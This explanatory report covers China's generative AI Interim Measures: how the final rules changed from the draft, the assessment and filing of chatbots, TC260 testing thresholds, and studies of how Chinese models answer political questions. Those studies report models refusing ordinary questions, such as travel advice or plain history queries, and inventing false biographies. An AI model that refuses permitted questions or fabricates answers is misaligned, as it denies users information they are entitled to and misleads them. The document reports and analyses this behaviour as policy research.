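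The removal of fines is the change that commentators most easily overstate. Sun and Zeng correctly note that the final text, unlike the draft, contains no references to fines. But the draft's fine applied only where no other legislation set a penalty, and Article 21 still directs the authorities first to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and other statutes. Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* (2023) likewise notes that deleting the capped fines did not affect regulators' power to impose financial penalties under related laws.

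Those penalties can be far larger. Under Article 66 of the Personal Information Protection Law, the maximum fine for a serious violation is 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover, at least 500 times the draft's maximum. The increased fines in the amended Cybersecurity Law may also apply. Neither law penalises ordinary factual mistakes as such, so a company that does too little about accuracy would probably face only a warning or an order to improve. A company that trains on unlawfully obtained personal data risks much larger fines.

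### Who asked for the changes?

Companies and scholars objected to the draft. Sun and Zeng name Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk among those who gave their views, along with research institutes attached to bodies like the industry ministry. Singer and Sheehan report that scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes, while Baidu and other large companies lobbied quietly. Baidu had an obvious interest because it had released a limited version of its chatbot, Ernie Bot, a month before the draft.

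Law firms that compared the two texts reached similar conclusions. Zhong Lun's *Comparative Analysis of China's New Generative AI Regulations* (2023) presents the new wording on accuracy and data as a response to commentators' criticism, and Duan and colleagues say the final text reflects many comments from industry and the public.

The evidence that critics influenced the changes is good but circumstantial. The best evidence, which Singer and Sheehan describe, is the match between what critics proposed and what the drafters changed. The order of events also fits, since the CAC approved the revised text less than two weeks after the consultation closed. But this doesn't show whose comments mattered, and officials may have noticed the problems themselves. Sun and Zeng say only that the input "appear[s]" to have played a role. Scholars' influence is easier to trace than private lobbying because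 their proposals were published and can be compared with the final text.

Singer and Sheehan also offer an economic explanation. In their view, Chinese leaders loosen control over technology when they feel behind and tighten it when they feel strong. The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 made China look behind, a month after the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips. Economic growth fell to 3.1 percent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. The planning commission, which is responsible for growth, became more important in AI policy and is listed directly after the CAC among the signatories of the final rules.

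ChatGPT, the chip controls and the weak growth figures explain why the leadership would have wanted lighter rules. But they all came before the April 2023 draft, so they don't explain why the CAC proposed such strict rules in the first place. Singer and Sheehan argue that the regulator began by following its established habits. The consultation and the involvement of other ministries are the most likely reasons it changed its position between April and July. The state of the economy made officials more receptive to critics, whose comments probably helped determine which clauses changed.

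## How a chatbot is checked before and after release

A Chinese start-up that has trained its own model and wants to offer the public a free chatbot that will talk about anything must first assess the chatbot's risks and file it with the CAC. After launch, the company must keep testing the chatbot, and officials can inspect it.

### Which services need an assessment

The April draft would have applied these steps to every public service, including, for example, an app that turned holiday photos into cartoons. Article 6 of the draft, translated by DigiChina as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), would have required providers to submit a security assessment to the CAC and file their algorithms before serving the public.

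Article 17 of the final text, in the version on AGORA, covers only services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning roughly those that can influence public opinion or get people to act together. The CAC already had an assessment procedure for such internet services, and the draft would have extended it to all generative AI offered to the public.

The Interim Measures do not define the phrase. The photo app has a good case for being exempt, but a chatbot that discusses politics with anyone does not, so the change does not help the start-up. Article 17 also omits the draft's explicit statement that the steps come before launch, although Pan and Xu (2026) interpret it as requiring them before launch in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*.

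App stores can also remove chatbot apps that lack the required licences. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store operator announced that it was removing almost 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services. According to the law firm Han Kun, the operator told developers that they lacked the licences required in China and referred them to the deep synthesis rules.

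### From clauses to numbers

The Interim Measures do not explain how to test a chatbot against the values clause. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, supplied a method in February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) reproduces the document in English. A provider could do the assessment itself or hire an agency, and had to submit the report when filing. An in-house report needed the signatures of the company's legal representative and the people responsible for safety and for legal matters. Failing one requirement did not automatically disqualify the application, because the provider could explain the failure and describe how it would fix it.

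A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. It kept nearly all the thresholds. The organisations that drafted it included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek, the national internet emergency centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

The letters GB/T mark a recommended standard. Most of its numbers are in an appendix "for reference", whereas TC260-003 had them in its main text. CSET, which translated the standard, doubts that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models often. But according to its introduction, the standard supports filing, so a company that wants to file has good reason to meet the numbers anyway.

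The standard lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of the core socialist values | 8 | inciting subversion, harming the nation's image, false and harmful information |
| Discrimination | 9 | by ethnicity, belief, sex or age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | infringing intellectual property, leaking trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | damaging someone's reputation or privacy |
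| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | grossly inaccurate or useless answers in health care or finance |

The eight risks in the values group repeat the banned content in Article 4(1) almost word for word, so in testing, an answer violates the core socialist values if it contains that content. TC260-003 had also told providers to guide their models towards "positive" content, but the 2025 standard dropped that instruction.

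Ordinary factual mistakes count among the 31 risks only for sensitive services, such as those providing medical information. Under the standard, all providers should use technical measures to reduce errors, but there is no pass mark for accuracy. This fits Article 4(5), which requires providers to make an effort to improve accuracy.

### Testing the start-up's chatbot

The start-up first checks a random sample from each source of training data, such as a website, before collecting anything from it. If more than 5 percent of the sample contains illegal or undesirable information, the start-up is not allowed to use that source. After collecting the data, it repeats the check and then filters all the data.

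An assessor later samples at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and checks them by hand. At least 96 percent must be free of illegal or undesirable information. Software checks at least 10 percent of the data, and at least 98 percent of that portion must pass.

*Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, CSET's translation of a draft companion standard, shows that these filters also catch criticism of Communist Party rule. TC260-003 also prohibited training on information blocked under Chinese cybersecurity rules. The 2025 standard does not include this prohibition, but its filtering requirements would catch much of the same material.

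Next the start-up writes three banks of questions, which it should update at least monthly:

- At least 2,000 questions test for all 31 risks. Each risk in the values group needs at least 50, which makes 400 for the group.
- At least 500 are questions that the chatbot should refuse. They cover the values and discrimination groups.
- At least 500 are questions that it should answer. They cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as gender and health.

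The table applies the thresholds to invented results for the start-up and to a chatbot that refuses every question.

| Check | Smallest sample | Threshold | Start-up's chatbot | Chatbot that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | at least 90% | 930 (93%), pass | pass |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% | 288 (96%), pass | 300 (100%), pass |
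| Refusals of questions it should answer | 300 questions | at most 5% | 24 (8%), fail | 300 (100%), fail |

The start-up has to cut its wrong refusals from 24 to 15 or fewer. If it does this by making the chatbot less cautious in general, the chatbot may also start answering questions it should refuse. It can answer only three more of those without falling below the required 285 refusals.

Refusing is safest under the values clause alone, but a chatbot that refuses everything fails the standard. It has to be able to explain how the National People's Congress works or who a wartime hero was without producing the banned content. Refusal is meant for questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously try to draw out illegal content. A plain question about June 1989 is neither, but a cautious company could still add it to its bank of questions to refuse.

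The company writes the questions and can also mark the answers, which is an obvious weakness. But the CAC does not rely only on the company's report. Pan and Xu quote the Carnegie Endowment's description of specialised CAC teams that audited models, focusing strongly on how they answered politically sensitive questions.

The pass mark is more lenient than the law, since a chatbot can pass with 100 bad answers out of 1,000, while Article 4(1) bans every one of them. The standard defines a model's output as what the model produces before any other processing. A company that leaves its model unrestricted and filters the answers would therefore not meet the 90 percent requirement as written, even if the filter works well, so it has a reason to train the restrictions into the model.

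### Filing

The start-up files through its local cyberspace office. If it had built its product directly on another company's filed model, for instance through a programming interface, it would only have needed to register with that office. In both cases it must show users the model's name and its filing or registration number.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives the totals four months earlier as 988 and 598. Filings grew by 26 percent and registrations by 60 percent, which suggests that many new products run on models that someone else has filed. In December the CAC's director, Zhuang, reported more than 1,300 filed services and over five billion registered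 users. The latter must mean accounts rather than people, since he puts China's online population at 1.125 billion.

Foreign companies use the procedure too. In July 2026 the CAC announced the filings of seven services that run on phones, including "Apple Intelligence", according to Yicai's *网信办发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026). The national standard requires such services to check generated content on the phone itself, for instance against a list of keywords, and to update the list when the phone is online.

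A general chatbot needs something close to government approval before release. Pan and Xu describe this as applying to all Chinese models, but Article 17 exempts services with no influence on public opinion. The CAC's notices list the services that completed filing but do not mention any rejections, so the failure rate is unknown.

### After release

Once the chatbot is online, the standard requires the start-up to screen what users type and to employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. The keyword list it uses in assessments should have at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly. After an important change to the model, the start-up has to repeat the security assessment.

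The company also has to publish a rule for suspending users who repeatedly enter illegal or undesirable material. TC260-003 set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, while the 2025 standard lets the company choose. Users can complain to the company or to the authorities. Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, inspectors can ask the company where its training data came from, how workers labelled the data and how its algorithms work.

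The CAC also runs campaigns against particular problems. On 30 April 2026 it announced a four-month campaign against AI misuse, which included checks on whether models had completed the required procedures and had safety review mechanisms, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that by early September the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps. MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) summarises an official count in July of more than 6 million posts but only 26,000 accounts. The later content total is lower, so the two counts probably use different categories and should not be added together.

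Little of what the CAC publicised in this campaign was openly political. The targets in Xinhua's September report are false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation of real people and harm to minors. The published examples include accounts that used AI to copy the faces and voices of public figures, and AI characters with sexually explicit profiles or dialogue.

Some cases are closer to the values clause. *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information* (Jiang, 2026) reports penalties for accounts that used AI to make up military information, which the regulator said had damaged the military's image. The CAC was more open about political filtering in its 2025 campaign. In its own account, quoted by Pan and Xu, it said that companies including the security firm 360 had become better at blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content". Neither of the 2026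 counts shows how much of the removed content was political.

Published penalties that cite the Interim Measures are also a poor guide to how the values clause is enforced. In April 2026 the CAC announced action against the video editor Jianying, the app Cat Box and the Jimeng AI website for labelling AI-generated content inadequately, which broke the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and the rules on labelling AI content. GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026) reports that local regulators summoned the companies, ordered corrections and issued warnings. The values clause probably has most of its effect earlier, when companies train and test their models and a disagreement with the regulator leaves no public record.

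### How Chinese models answer political questions

Outsiders can still test the models. Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had suppressed on social media.

| Model | Origin | Refusals when asked in Chinese |
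|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | China | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | China | 10% |
| Five Llama and GPT models (2023 and 2025) | United States | 0 to 2.8% |

The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals. Between 8 and 22 percent of the Chinese models' responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

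The models could still pass the national standard despite these refusal rates, because most of the questions are far more sensitive than those a provider would put in its bank of questions that the model should answer. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current services. Some refusals look like mistakes. DeepSeek would not give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

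Models from outside China also avoid some political content. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages. They found refusals or selective omissions in models from every region, mostly tailored to the provider's home audience. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and compared how favourable the descriptions were. The results differed by region, and Chinese models aimed at the home market differed from those aimed abroad. The large gap in refusals in Pan and Xu's study is therefore better evidence of state censorship than political bias alone would be.

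### The rule, the training data or a filter?

This behaviour could also have causes other than the Interim Measures. Chinese developers train on text that censors have already cut, and they can add filters around a model without changing the model itself.

Censored training text can affect a model even if no one instructs the developer to censor it. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021) compared simple classifiers built from Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia in China, with ones built from Chinese-language Wikipedia. One test headline reported that Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. The Baidu classifier labelled it negative, while the Wikipedia classifier and a human reader labelled it positive.

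Pan and Xu found that the Chinese models refused less often in English than in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. If censored Chinese text were the main cause of the refusals, the Chinese models should have answered much more freely in English. Missing text could explain why a model invents a biography for Liu Xiaobo, but it does not explain a stock apology well. The gap between Chinese and foreign models also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which counts against a general lack of ability as the cause.

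Filters on the hosted service clearly account for some of the restriction. In manual tests, Pan and Xu saw services end and delete whole conversations, which a model cannot do by itself. But users who download a model and run it on their own computers do not get the company's filters. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Naseh and colleagues on DeepSeek's R1, which found that the model's refusals persisted across languages and carried over to smaller models trained on its output. At least part of the restriction is therefore in the model, as one would expect given that the official test applies to unfiltered output.

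The regulations are the most likely reason developers put it there, though the evidence is not conclusive. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study released before the Interim Measures took effect, refused least often. But one model is weak evidence, and its university origins may also explain the difference. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish cause. It also cannot separate the effect of the values clause from that of the Cybersecurity Law and the 2019 content provisions, which Chinese companies would have to follow even without Article 4(1).

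The restrictions can also remain after a company adapts a downloaded model. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, describes research by the China Media Project on foreign companies that adapted DeepSeek's model. Some tried to remove its pro-Party bias, not always successfully, while others did not try. The project also examined a Ugandan chatbot based on Alibaba's Qwen-3 and found that it repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government.
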